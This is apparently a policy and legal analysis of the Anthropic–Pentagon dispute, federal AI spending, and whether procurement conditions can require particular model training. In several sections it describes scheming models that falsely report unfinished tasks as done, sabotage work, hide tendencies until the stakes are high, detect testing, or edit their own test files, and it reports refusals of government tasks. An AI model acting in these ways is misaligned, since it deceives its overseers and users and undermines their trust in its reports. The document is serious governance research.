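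The full court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The exclusion remains in force because the court refused in April to suspend it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

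### Pressure against safety, or a demand for a dependable product?

On one reading, a powerful buyer tried to make a developer abandon a safety decision. Anthropic had concluded from its own testing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government threatened the company instead of disputing the finding. The penalties went far beyond taking the Pentagon's business elsewhere, and Anthropic estimated that together they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Other developers could reasonably conclude that selling to the Pentagon means keeping quiet about what their models can't safely do.

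On the other reading, the Pentagon wanted a product that works when soldiers need it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Claude had refused tasks from government users. Michael also told the court that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two bans if officials called the company in real time, which is a poor arrangement during a battle. Within the law, elected governments normally decide how to use the weapons they buy.

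The second reading explains the demand fairly well, since any military would want to settle such questions before relying on a supplier, but it explains the punishment poorly. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, so the Pentagon could have had a more dependable supplier without an order for the whole government to drop Claude. It is also odd to threaten, in the same meeting, both to compel a company to supply a product and to ban that product as a security risk.

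In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the "all lawful uses" term would not have protected the company. The appeals court, however, upheld the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept that term. If Lin is right, the government's real objection was to Anthropic's control over training, and no wording about permitted uses could have resolved it.

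### Can safety training be a supply chain risk?

Under the majority's reading, it probably can. The two bans at the centre of the dispute existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could have removed them by deleting a few lines. But the court also relied on refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude. A developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to remove any refusal that officials might consider unreasonable, at least from the version the military uses. The ruling doesn't order anyone to retrain a model, however, and neither court described a developer that had done so.

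The effect on training against scheming could be positive or negative. A model trained to refuse and alert someone when it can't follow its anti-scheming rules might stop halfway through a military task, as the majority feared. A scheming model might instead report an unfinished task as complete, which should worry a commander more because nobody would know to send someone else.

The statute seems poorly suited to this second danger because it applies only when someone manipulates the product, and a developer that accidentally trains a model to scheme has arguably not done that. The Pentagon can therefore use the law against a developer that openly limits its model, but perhaps not against one that never checked its model for hidden aims.

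The Pentagon's stated fear closely resembles the fear of scheming. Lawfare, a legal publication, summarises the government's concern at a July hearing as a worry about "undisclosed guardrails" that reflect the company's private view of morality. In both cases, the buyer fears that training has given the model a hidden tendency that will appear only when the stakes are high. The main difference is whether the developer intended that tendency.

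Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model. That was sound on the evidence she had, because the government offered nothing to contradict it. But the Pentagon's evaluators test a model by giving it prompts that mimic real uses and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Such tests are less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested.

Training records would have addressed the Pentagon's fear more directly than a promise about lawful use. The department could have asked Anthropic which refusals it had deliberately trained into its models and what had changed between versions. Both statutes require the Secretary to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" before excluding a supplier. The department could have considered requesting this information as one such measure, but Lin found no sign that it had considered any.

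The government conceded that every frontier model is a similar black box, so the same request would make sense for Anthropic's competitors. It would also fit the "any lawful use" policy, because requiring developers to keep and share training records does not restrict what the military may do with a model.

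## How much does government business matter to frontier developers?

Frontier developers get very little of their revenue from government contracts. Anthropic puts the share below 1 percent. The government matters more as a future customer and as an influence on other customers. Even so, a developer would probably refuse a training practice that noticeably delayed or weakened its commercial models.

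### What federal agencies spend on AI

A contract's ceiling is the most an agency may spend under it. An obligation is money the agency has legally committed, for example by placing an order, and an outlay is money it has paid. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* reports $7.2 billion in obligations under federal AI contracts in 2026, compared with $91.8 billion in potential value if agencies used every contract to the full. Agencies had committed about 8% of that potential value, and they may have paid out less.

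Spending has risen steeply since 2024, although Brookings' figures for the rise are inconsistent. Brookings reports an increase of 966 percent to $7.2 billion, which doesn't fit its 2024 starting point of $355 million. *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, a summary of the same research by the consulting firm BP3, gives a starting point of $675 million, which does fit.

The Pentagon accounts for 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts counted in IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, and for 98.9 percent of their total potential value. Much of the money probably never reaches a frontier developer, because nearly all of it falls into two broad industry categories, one for information businesses and one for professional, scientific and technical services, which includes consultants and research contractors.

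Totals also depend on the definition of AI. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* finds $5.6 billion in obligations over three years. That averages almost $1.9 billion a year, nearly three times the $675 million that BP3 gives for 2024.

Sales through other companies are even harder to count. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the Pentagon reportedly used Claude through its contract with the software company Palantir. Federal records of such a purchase show a payment to Palantir for a product that includes much more than Claude. A cloud provider may also send an agency one bill for storage, computing and several developers' models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money reaches each developer, and the developer itself may record the sale as business with a private company.

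### How small is the government's share?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year. The Pentagon requested $66 billion for all its information technology in fiscal 2026, according to *DOD’s $66B IT budget pivots to AI and efficiency* (Iseler, 2026).

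The government's influence on a developer shrinks when its spending grows more slowly than other customers' spending. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon agreement comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. A few months earlier, at the end of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, so the same $100 million a year would have been 1.1 percent.

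The 0.15 percent figure could be too high because it treats the contract's ceiling as revenue. If the Pentagon had committed only 8 percent of that ceiling, the quarterly amount would have been about $2 million. The figure could also be too low because it leaves out other agencies, sales through Palantir and cloud providers, and any later contracts the first one might have led to.

Government agency contracts account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's report on the company's prospectus, *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). It is unclear whether this includes sales through other companies. Anthropic's court filings suggest a similar share. AllMind's news summary *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* reports that the company cut its forecast of recurring public-sector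 revenue for 2026 from over $500 million to about $350 million. The lower figure is about 0.5 percent of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Other developers may depend on the government more. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, told investors that strong relationships with US agencies are critical to its business. The government may therefore have more influence over xAI through SpaceX's rocket contracts than through what it pays for Grok. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published a comparable share. Google's is presumably tiny, since its parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

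### Why sell a model for a dollar?

Some of the 2025 deals brought in almost nothing. OneGov is a GSA programme that negotiates prices for the whole government directly with technology companies. In August 2025 OpenAI used it to offer agencies ChatGPT for $1 each for a year. Anthropic matched that price, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents. xAI's 42-cent deal came a month later. Brookings counts 441 federal agencies, so OpenAI would have earned $441 if all of them had accepted.

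Running the models costs far more than that, so the companies must have wanted something else. They may have hoped to charge full price once officials relied on their assistants, or to use the government's trust to reassure cautious private customers. GSA is still signing discount deals through OneGov. Konkel (2026) reports in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a small Maryland firm agreed in October 2026 to discounts lasting until September 2028.

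An agency that pays a dollar for an AI assistant can't put much pressure on the developer by withholding payment. It can threaten to exclude the developer from later, more valuable contracts, but this threat weakens as staff come to depend on the product. The low prices show that developers expected to gain more from government business than it cost to run the assistants. Offering assistants at these prices is a much smaller commitment than changing how they train every model.

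### Pressure through contractors, suppliers and reputation

The government can also affect a developer's sales to everyone else. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) points out that Hegseth's February 2026 ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic, because Nvidia does business with the military. Losing a vital chip supplier could harm a developer far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer.

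The formal designation was much narrower. Anthropic told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. An aircraft manufacturer could not use Claude to fulfil a Pentagon order, but could still use it to plan its commercial business. Some contractors might drop a banned model anyway to avoid having to keep the two kinds of work separate.

Anthropic's court filings from March 2026 are the best evidence of what this pressure can cost. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, who estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone. Across the whole business, Rao thought the losses could reach "multiple billions", depending on how broadly customers read the ban. AllMind lists several deals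 that had already suffered:

- One customer paused a $15 million deal.
- Two financial firms refused to close deals worth $80 million together unless they could cancel whenever they wanted.
- Another client cut a $10 million deal by $5 million.

Anthropic had an interest in large estimates because it needed to show serious harm to persuade a court to block the government's actions. The individual deals are better evidence than the forecast because they reflect choices customers had already made. They add up to about $100 million, much less than "multiple billions".

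Anthropic's later results also suggest that most commercial customers stayed. In April it had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time, according to figures from the corporate card company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). However, these results don't show what a broad and lasting ban would do. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) records that a judge temporarily blocked one of the two designations on March 26.

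Anthropic still tells investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the dispute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how large the loss is likely to be.

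Classified work also gives the government influence over developers. A developer needs staff with security clearances and approved systems before it can put a model on a classified network. The clearances and approvals take a long time to obtain and have little value outside government work, so a developer that falls out with the government loses much of what it invested in them. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks.

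Future contracts could be worth much more than current ones. Anonymous insiders told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that a lasting blacklist could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years, though this estimate is hard to check. A loss of $20 billion over five years, for example, would average $4 billion a year, or about 6 percent of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

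The government can also hurt a developer without using its role as a customer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. Fortune (2026) concluded that the government was "willing to switch off [Anthropic's] flagship product overnight". A developer might accept an unwelcome contract term to stay on good terms with an administration that has this power, even if the contract is worth little.

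### When would a developer comply?

A simple model shows how these sums might affect a developer's choice. It uses three yearly amounts:

- **G** is the profit that depends on government business, including private sales the developer would lose by falling out with the government.
- **c** is the cost of adopting a practice in all its models, including sales lost because the models are later or less useful.
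- **v** is the cost of making and maintaining a separate version that complies.

The developer chooses the cheaper of c and v, provided it costs less than G. If both cost more than G, the developer gives up the government business.

Anthropic's forecast of $350 million in public-sector revenue gives a rough starting point for G. At the 11 percent adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports, the profit on that revenue would be about $39 million. But this would understate G, because the margin includes fixed costs, many of which Anthropic would still have to pay if the government left. If losing the government's business would lose Anthropic 50 cents of profit per dollar of revenue, G is $175 million. The costs in the table are invented to show how the choice works.

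| Practice | c | v | Choice when G is $175 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of what training rewarded | $10 million | $60 million | Adopt it for all models |
| Extra post-training that causes more refusals | $400 million | $30 million | Build a separate version |
| Filtering pretraining data, which delays release | $600 million | $1 billion | Walk away |

Even small commercial losses can exceed G. If half of each lost dollar of sales would have been profit, losing about 1.2 percent of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate would cost the company $400 million.

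If the government budget G rises above $600 million, the developer filters the data for all its models, because a second pretraining run would cost even more. But no budget changes the choice about extra post-training. The developer still builds a separate version for the government for $30 million, and everyone else gets the old model. The $30 million is a plausible order of magnitude only if the developer can reuse most of its existing work. Anthropic already makes custom models for national security customers, so a separate version would not be a new kind of project for it.

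If the government refused to accept a separate version, the developer would give up government business and lose $175 million rather than comply and lose $400 million. To make it comply, the government would need to raise G above $400 million or pay part of the cost itself. If the government allowed a separate version, it would have to pay the developer at least $370 million a year to make general adoption equally attractive. That payment to one developer would equal about 5 percent of federal AI obligations in 2026.

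In the model, the government always carries out its threat. In March, however, insiders cited by Axios described Claude as far better for warfare than any competing model, and a government that needs a product that badly may waive its conditions. If the developer sees only a 30 percent chance of losing the business, its expected loss is about $53 million. The choices in the table would stay the same, because record keeping and the separate version would each cost less than that. If the chance is below about 17 percent, the developer would no longer build the separate version. But the Pentagon did exclude Anthropic, so developers can't dismiss such threats entirely.

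Developers also care about things other than profit. Anthropic says it gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is roughly as much as it earns from the public sector. It could also afford to lose its government business, since Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion. A company that is willing and able to give up revenue might adopt a costly safety practice that the model predicts it would reject.

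The cost c also depends on what competitors do. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but won't slow AI development unless the whole industry does. A purchasing condition that applied to every supplier would reduce developers' fear of going first. But a developer might then be tempted to refuse the condition and sell a better or earlier model to private customers while its competitors complied. A law that applied to all developers would remove that option.

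### Could other buyers do more?

Private companies spend far more than governments. MediaPost reports that business customers provide over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year. At the third-quarter rate, business customers would spend about $54 billion a year, more than 150 times the forecast for the public sector. If business customers demanded a training practice, a developer would struggle to limit it to a separate version of its model, because these customers buy the main commercial product.

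Businesses have less reason than governments to ask for conditions on how models are trained. A company that uses a model to write software wants it to be good and cheap, and some of the harm from a scheming model could fall on other people. In June, Axios reported that businesses were pushing back against the cost of AI, so they are unlikely to champion practices that raise it. Still, large customers do negotiate when they feel at risk. The two financial firms that wanted cancellation rights had deals averaging $40 million. Nine deals of that size would bring in about as much revenue as Anthropic forecasts from the public sector, assuming each covered one year.

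US states are much smaller customers. The median state AI contract was worth about $1 million in a 2023 dataset of more than 600 contracts, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Many of those contracts were probably not for frontier models. But states can combine their purchases. One state negotiates a contract, and other states and local governments can use it without running their own competition. A clause requiring training records could therefore reach many buyers through one negotiation. If the clause were badly written, all of those buyers could be stuck with it for years, because some state contracts last a decade or more.

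Allied governments do not appear to buy frontier models together yet. If ten of them each added $50 million to the $175 million of profit that depends on the US government, G would rise to $675 million, enough to make the developer in the table filter its pretraining data for everyone. The allies would have to agree on which data to exclude, and keep to that agreement even if the developer offered one of them a discount to drop the demand. Their combined purchases would not lead the developer to extend the extra post-training to other customers, because one separate version could serve all eleven governments.

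## How far may US agencies use purchasing to govern a company's training?

An agency has wide freedom to choose what it buys but much less to decide how a supplier runs the rest of its business. A hypothetical contract might require a developer to promise that it trained the model it sells to the agency in a particular way (a single-model condition), or that it will train all its models that way (an every-model condition). Current law probably allows a carefully drafted single-model condition. An every-model condition would be open to challenge under purchasing law, and perhaps under the First Amendment. Authorisation by Congress would remove the purchasing-law problem but not any First Amendment problem.

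### The President's power under the Procurement Act

A President who wants the same condition in every agency's contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. The Act's stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying things, and it lets the President prescribe policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out. Courts disagree about how much power these two provisions together give him.

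The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reads the President's purchasing powers broadly. In AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979), unions challenged President Carter's order that companies with large government contracts follow wage and price standards that were voluntary for everyone else. The court upheld the order because it found a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between the standards and lower government costs, but said it was not giving the President a blank check. In 2003 the same court upheld George W. Bush's order that contractors post notices about the right not to join a union, on the theory that informed employees work better. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the court called the test "lenient" enough to allow an order that might well raise the government's costs.

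The Ninth Circuit read the Act narrowly in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), a case about President Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. Two of the three judges held that the Act's statement of purpose gives the President no power by itself, and that he may only carry out the operative provisions, which mostly tell agencies how to run their own purchasing. The majority warned that a broader reading would let him make contractors certify that their employees take vitamins and exercise three times a week, an example it took from another court. Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented, arguing that agencies already have the power to set contract terms and that the Act lets the President direct how they use it.

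Even the D.C. Circuit's reading has a limit. In Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996), the court struck down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Federal labour law lets employers hire permanent replacements, and the court held that the President could not use purchasing to take that option away.

| Case | Presidential order | Result | Status |
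|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO v. Kahn (D.C. Circuit, 1979) | Wage and price standards | Upheld | Still good law in that court |
| Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (D.C. Circuit, 1996) | Ban on permanently replacing strikers | Struck down | Still good law in that court |
| Kentucky v. Biden (Sixth Circuit, 2022 and 2023) | Vaccination of contractors' staff | Probably unlawful | Biden revoked the order in 2023; other courts still cite the reasoning |
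| Georgia v. President (Eleventh Circuit, 2022) | Vaccination | Probably unlawful | As above |
| Louisiana v. Biden (Fifth Circuit, 2022) | Vaccination | Probably unlawful | As above |
| Mayes v. Biden (Ninth Circuit, 2023) | Vaccination | Upheld | Vacated as moot, so not a precedent |
| Bradford v. Department of Labor (Tenth Circuit, 2024) | $15 minimum wage | Upheld | The Supreme Court declined review in January 2025; Trump revoked the order that March |
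| Nebraska v. Su (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | $15 minimum wage | Beyond the President's power | Trump revoked the order in March 2025 |
| Texas v. Trump (Fifth Circuit, February 2025) | $15 minimum wage | Upheld | Vacated as moot in March 2025 |

The count can change quickly, as it did in the last case. Bloomberg Government's *Fifth Cir. Backs Biden $15 Contractor Wage, Adding to Split* (2025) reported a win for the broad reading, but seven weeks later the Fifth Circuit vacated the decision in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) because Trump had since revoked the wage order. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the scope of the Act. In March 2026, the firm still counted the Ninth Circuit among the courts with a narrow view.

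Each appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region, so the outcome may depend on where a developer sues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

A single-model condition would probably pass the D.C. Circuit's test. The government wastes money if a model quietly sabotages its work or reports unfinished tasks as done, so training that makes this less likely is clearly linked to efficient purchasing. The link is weaker for an every-model condition, because an agency gains little when a bank's chatbot becomes more honest. Kahn still gives an every-model condition some support, since Carter's standards covered a company's pay and prices generally. The government might also argue that a scheming model could attack federal systems no matter who had bought it, though that argument is more about national security than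 economical purchasing.

A presidential order imposing either condition would be vulnerable under the Ninth Circuit's approach. The operative provision most likely to support such an order lets an agency specify its needs when it prepares a particular purchase. A President would therefore be safer telling agencies to consider a single-model condition for each purchase than ordering them to include it in every contract.

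The government would also need better evidence than it had for the minimum wage order. The Labor Department expected that order to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and did not quantify the savings. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the order would fail even the broad test. A training order could easily have the same weakness, because nobody yet knows how much scheming models cost the government.

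Agencies face a further difficulty when a developer sells to them through a reseller. The Ninth Circuit held that the wage order also went too far by covering subcontractors and licensees. In 1981 the Fourth Circuit, which otherwise reads the Act fairly broadly, held that insuring government contractors was not enough to bring an insurance company under an anti-discrimination order.

A sweeping order could also conflict with the major questions doctrine, which requires officials to have clear permission from Congress for certain new decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to the vaccine mandate. The Ninth Circuit did not apply it to the minimum wage, because earlier Presidents had used the Act for similar labour conditions. A condition on how a company trains all its models would have no such history. The closest precedent, the 2025 order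 on unbiased AI, leaves training methods to the vendor.

### What the newest orders add

Presidents have not become more cautious about the Act. In March 2026, Trump used it to bar contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities" (Executive Order 14398). In October, Judge Adam Abelson in Maryland refused to suspend the order, reasoning that it prohibits only intentional discrimination, which was already illegal (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The government could defend a condition on AI training this way only if another law already required the practice.

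Lawyers for the groups that sued say Abelson also confirmed that the order covers only work on the contract containing the clause. If they are right, the decision supports a condition covering a single model, but not one covering every model.

According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*, the plaintiffs in the same lawsuit say that the order's requirement that contractors accept liability under the False Claims Act has too weak a link to economical purchasing. A developer could make the same argument against an order that required a signed statement about its training, though the link would be stronger if the agency were paying more for a model because of how the developer had trained it.

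In November 2026 Trump invoked the Act again in the executive order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026). Tillipman objects in *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026) that the order forces contractors to risk either going out of business or later being held in contempt. Disputes over orders like this one could finally bring the Act before the Supreme Court, and a ruling for the narrow reading would weaken any later order on AI training.

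### What the acquisition statutes allow an agency to demand

An agency can write its own specification without a presidential order, but it must follow the federal purchasing statutes. Since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy, as far as practicable, commercial products that suppliers already sell to other customers. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed in support of Anthropic, quotes a Senate report on the reasons. Congress wanted to avoid paying for research, speed up purchasing and reduce the need for "detailed design specifications or expensive product testing".

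When an agency buys a commercial product or service, the law also lets it add only clauses that implement a statute or executive order or are consistent with standard commercial practice. A valid executive order would therefore let an agency add a training clause that it might not be able to add on its own. If a court struck down the order, the agency could no longer use it to justify the clause.

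Without an order, an agency could argue that a practice has become customary. That argument would be easier to make for keeping training records, if most developers already keep them, than for filtering pretraining data in a way no developer has tried. The FAR has also long allowed officials to approve a waiver for unusual terms. A special government version of a model could still be a commercial product, because the statutory definition includes products with minor modifications for federal use. Extra post-training might count as minor, but a separate pretraining run almost certainly would not.

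The every-model condition is harder to describe as customary. Many large companies make suppliers sign codes of conduct that cover the supplier's whole business, but these usually deal with subjects such as child labour and bribery. A customer telling a supplier how to make products for other buyers would be much more unusual.

Another statute, 41 U.S.C. 3306, restricts conditions that shut out competitors. An agency may include a restrictive condition only "to the extent necessary" to meet its needs, or as another law authorises, and the purchase must still allow full and open competition. If only one developer uses a required training method, its competitors can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal purchases. The agency would then have to show that the restriction is reasonably necessary.

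If a condition covers only the model an agency buys, the agency's justification could depend on how it will use the model. An agency that gives a model access to its payment systems has good reason to care about hidden aims, especially if tests can't rule them out. An agency that wants help drafting press releases has a weaker case. If the condition covers every model the developer makes, the agency would have to explain why it needs changes to products it will never use. It might argue that a company-wide rule is the only one it can verify, because separate production lines are hard to inspect. That argument could work if the agency had seriously considered narrower options, such as inspecting one model's records.

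Before requiring a training method, an agency should consider alternatives such as testing, record keeping or limits on the model's access. The Ninth Circuit held that the Labor Department had acted arbitrarily by not considering alternatives to a $15 minimum wage, and that a presidential order did not excuse that failure. A training rule issued without such a comparison would be open to the same objection.

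### Can an agency skip public comment?

A class deviation can bring a new clause into use within a month. After Trump's March 26 order on DEI, the FAR Council issued a model deviation with a new clause on April 17 and told agencies to start using it a week later, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Moves Quickly on DEI Executive Order*.

A court may treat the deviation as a rule issued without the required public comment. Federal law generally requires agencies to invite comment, usually for 60 days, on purchasing policies that have a significant effect outside the government or impose significant costs on contractors. Officials can postpone the comment period only when urgent and compelling circumstances make it impracticable. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, a group of states argues in Maryland v. Hegseth that agencies unlawfully skipped public comment when they carried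 out the DEI order. The case was still pending in October.

If the states win, GSA's AI clause could also be vulnerable, although GSA at least published two drafts and took comments before it issued its deviation. A costly training condition would need the full process more than most clauses do, because public comment would let developers explain what a practice costs, and the agency's replies would become part of the evidence a court later reviewed. The process would apply to both conditions, but an agency would find it much harder to argue that an every-model condition had no significant effect outside the government.

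### Are training choices a form of speech?

The First Amendment matters here only if choosing how to train a model is a form of expression, which no Supreme Court decision has settled. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, makes the fullest argument that it is, in a brief for Anthropic filed together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others. People at Anthropic choose Claude's training data and the principles it should follow, and those choices shape what it says and refuses to say. FIRE compares these choices to editing a newspaper. It relies on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's decisions about which posts to show as protected expression.

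FIRE also quotes the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who writes that making companies train models on set principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". FIRE cites a March 2026 ruling that applied First Amendment scrutiny to xAI's claims against California, though a court can scrutinise a law and still uphold it. FIRE was defending a company under pressure to remove safeguards, but its argument would equally protect a developer that refused to add them.

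Critics can reply that Moody concerned platforms that excluded messages they disliked. The majority said it was not ruling on algorithms that respond only to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that when a company leaves decisions to an AI tool, the results may not express anyone's views. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. FIRE answers that Claude works only because people give it "human editorial directions", so the model's apparent independence makes no difference.

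That answer is persuasive for some training choices and weak for others. A developer that writes principles about honesty and trains a model to reason from them is making something close to an editorial decision, whereas one that stops a model from editing its own test files is fixing a fault and expresses no opinion. The government has more room to regulate conduct when its reason is unrelated to any message, even if the regulation also affects some speech. A court would therefore probably be more suspicious of a clause requiring deliberative alignment on the government's own list of rules than of a clause about faulty graders.

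Record keeping would raise the fewest problems, but it would still raise some. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2024 that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define contested categories such as hate speech. An agency should therefore ask for facts, such as whether any grader scored the model's written reasoning, rather than the developer's opinion of its own values.

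### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

Even if a court treated some training choices as speech, the government could still be selective about what it buys. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which also supported Anthropic, concedes that an agency may refuse to contract with a company that cannot fulfil its terms, and may consider the limits a vendor puts on its product. It relies on Rust v. Sullivan (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that they did not counsel abortion within the funded project. The clinics could still counsel abortion outside the project with other money.

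The limit on agencies' use of purchasing comes from Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013). Congress had offered organisations money to fight HIV and AIDS on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Although the organisations could have refused the money, the Supreme Court struck down the condition because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme.

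This distinction closely matches the two training conditions. A single-model condition defines the product that the government pays for, while an every-model condition uses the government's money to control models that other customers pay for. The every-model condition would therefore be at serious risk of being struck down if the required training counted as expression.

The government has two good replies. First, the 2013 case involved a demand that organisations profess a belief, whereas a developer can search its training tasks for rewarded cheating without professing anything. Second, the government has sometimes kept company-wide conditions in place. A Trump order from January 2025 requires contractors to certify that they operate no illegal DEI programmes anywhere in the company, and National Law Review reports that in February 2026 the Fourth Circuit lifted an injunction against Trump's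 earlier DEI orders. But that certification covers only illegal programmes, and companies have no constitutional right to break a valid anti-discrimination law, so the example gives little support for requiring a training method that the government has no other power to require.

### Punishing a developer that objects

The First Amendment can also protect contractors from retaliation for criticising the government. The Supreme Court held this in Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish collector who had publicly criticised county officials. Courts must still weigh the government's interests as a customer. The Court left open whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

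An agency could therefore reject a model for failing either training condition, as long as that condition was lawful. But if the model met the condition, rejecting it because the developer had called the condition foolish in a newspaper would be unlawful. Proving that motive is difficult. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, explains that the company must show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the harm it suffered.

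In Anthropic's case, a district judge found retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit, ruling under a different statute, did not. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. That would hurt training policy, because developers know most about whether a proposed practice works. An agency could reduce the risk by putting the training condition and the evidence for it in the solicitation and keeping its officials from attacking companies that object.

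### Limits on state buyers

The Procurement Act does not apply to states, which each have their own purchasing laws. The main extra limit on a state is that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Under the market-participant doctrine, this limit often does not apply when a state acts like an ordinary customer, but it does apply when the state uses its spending to regulate.

Two Supreme Court cases show where the limit lies. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), Wisconsin refused for three years to buy from any company that had violated federal labour law three times within five years. The Court struck the policy down because the state was punishing past conduct unrelated to its purchases, and Congress had left such punishment to federal officials. In the Boston Harbor case (1993), a Massachusetts agency required the contractors cleaning up the harbour to accept a labour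 agreement that banned strikes. The Court allowed it because the agency was trying to keep a large project on schedule, as a private owner might.

A condition that covers only the model a state buys resembles the Boston Harbor agreement, since the state would be protecting the quality of its purchase. A condition that covers every model the company trains is closer to the policy in Gould. It also resembles a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business in Burma, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000 because it interfered with federal sanctions.

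All three cases depended on an existing federal statute. If Congress has passed no law that covers or conflicts with a state's training condition, even a condition that applies to every model might survive this challenge. A later federal law on AI could change that, so states have reason to watch whether any such law exempts their purchasing. The First Amendment applies to states as it does to federal agencies.

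### What Congress could authorise

Congress could remove most of the statutory problems by passing a law, as it has done for wages. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the Procurement Act with three statutes that expressly require contractors to pay at least the prevailing local wage to people who work on government contracts. A law on frontier models could similarly specify a training practice, apply it to commercial purchases and require a signed certification. It could also give inspectors access to training records and extend the duty to developers that sell through resellers.

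Congress can also set conditions on what a company does outside its government contracts. A 2018 law bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if the companies never use it for government work. A condition covering all of a company's models would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress explicitly authorized it in the same way than if it rested on a presidential order.

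Authorization from Congress would not settle the free-speech question, because Congress itself wrote the condition that the Supreme Court rejected in 2013. However, the Court held in Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006) that a funding condition is constitutional if Congress could impose the same requirement directly. If a training practice is ordinary business conduct, Congress could probably require it of every developer directly under its power over interstate commerce. Buying a few subscriptions would not give Congress the same power over a practice that is protected expression.

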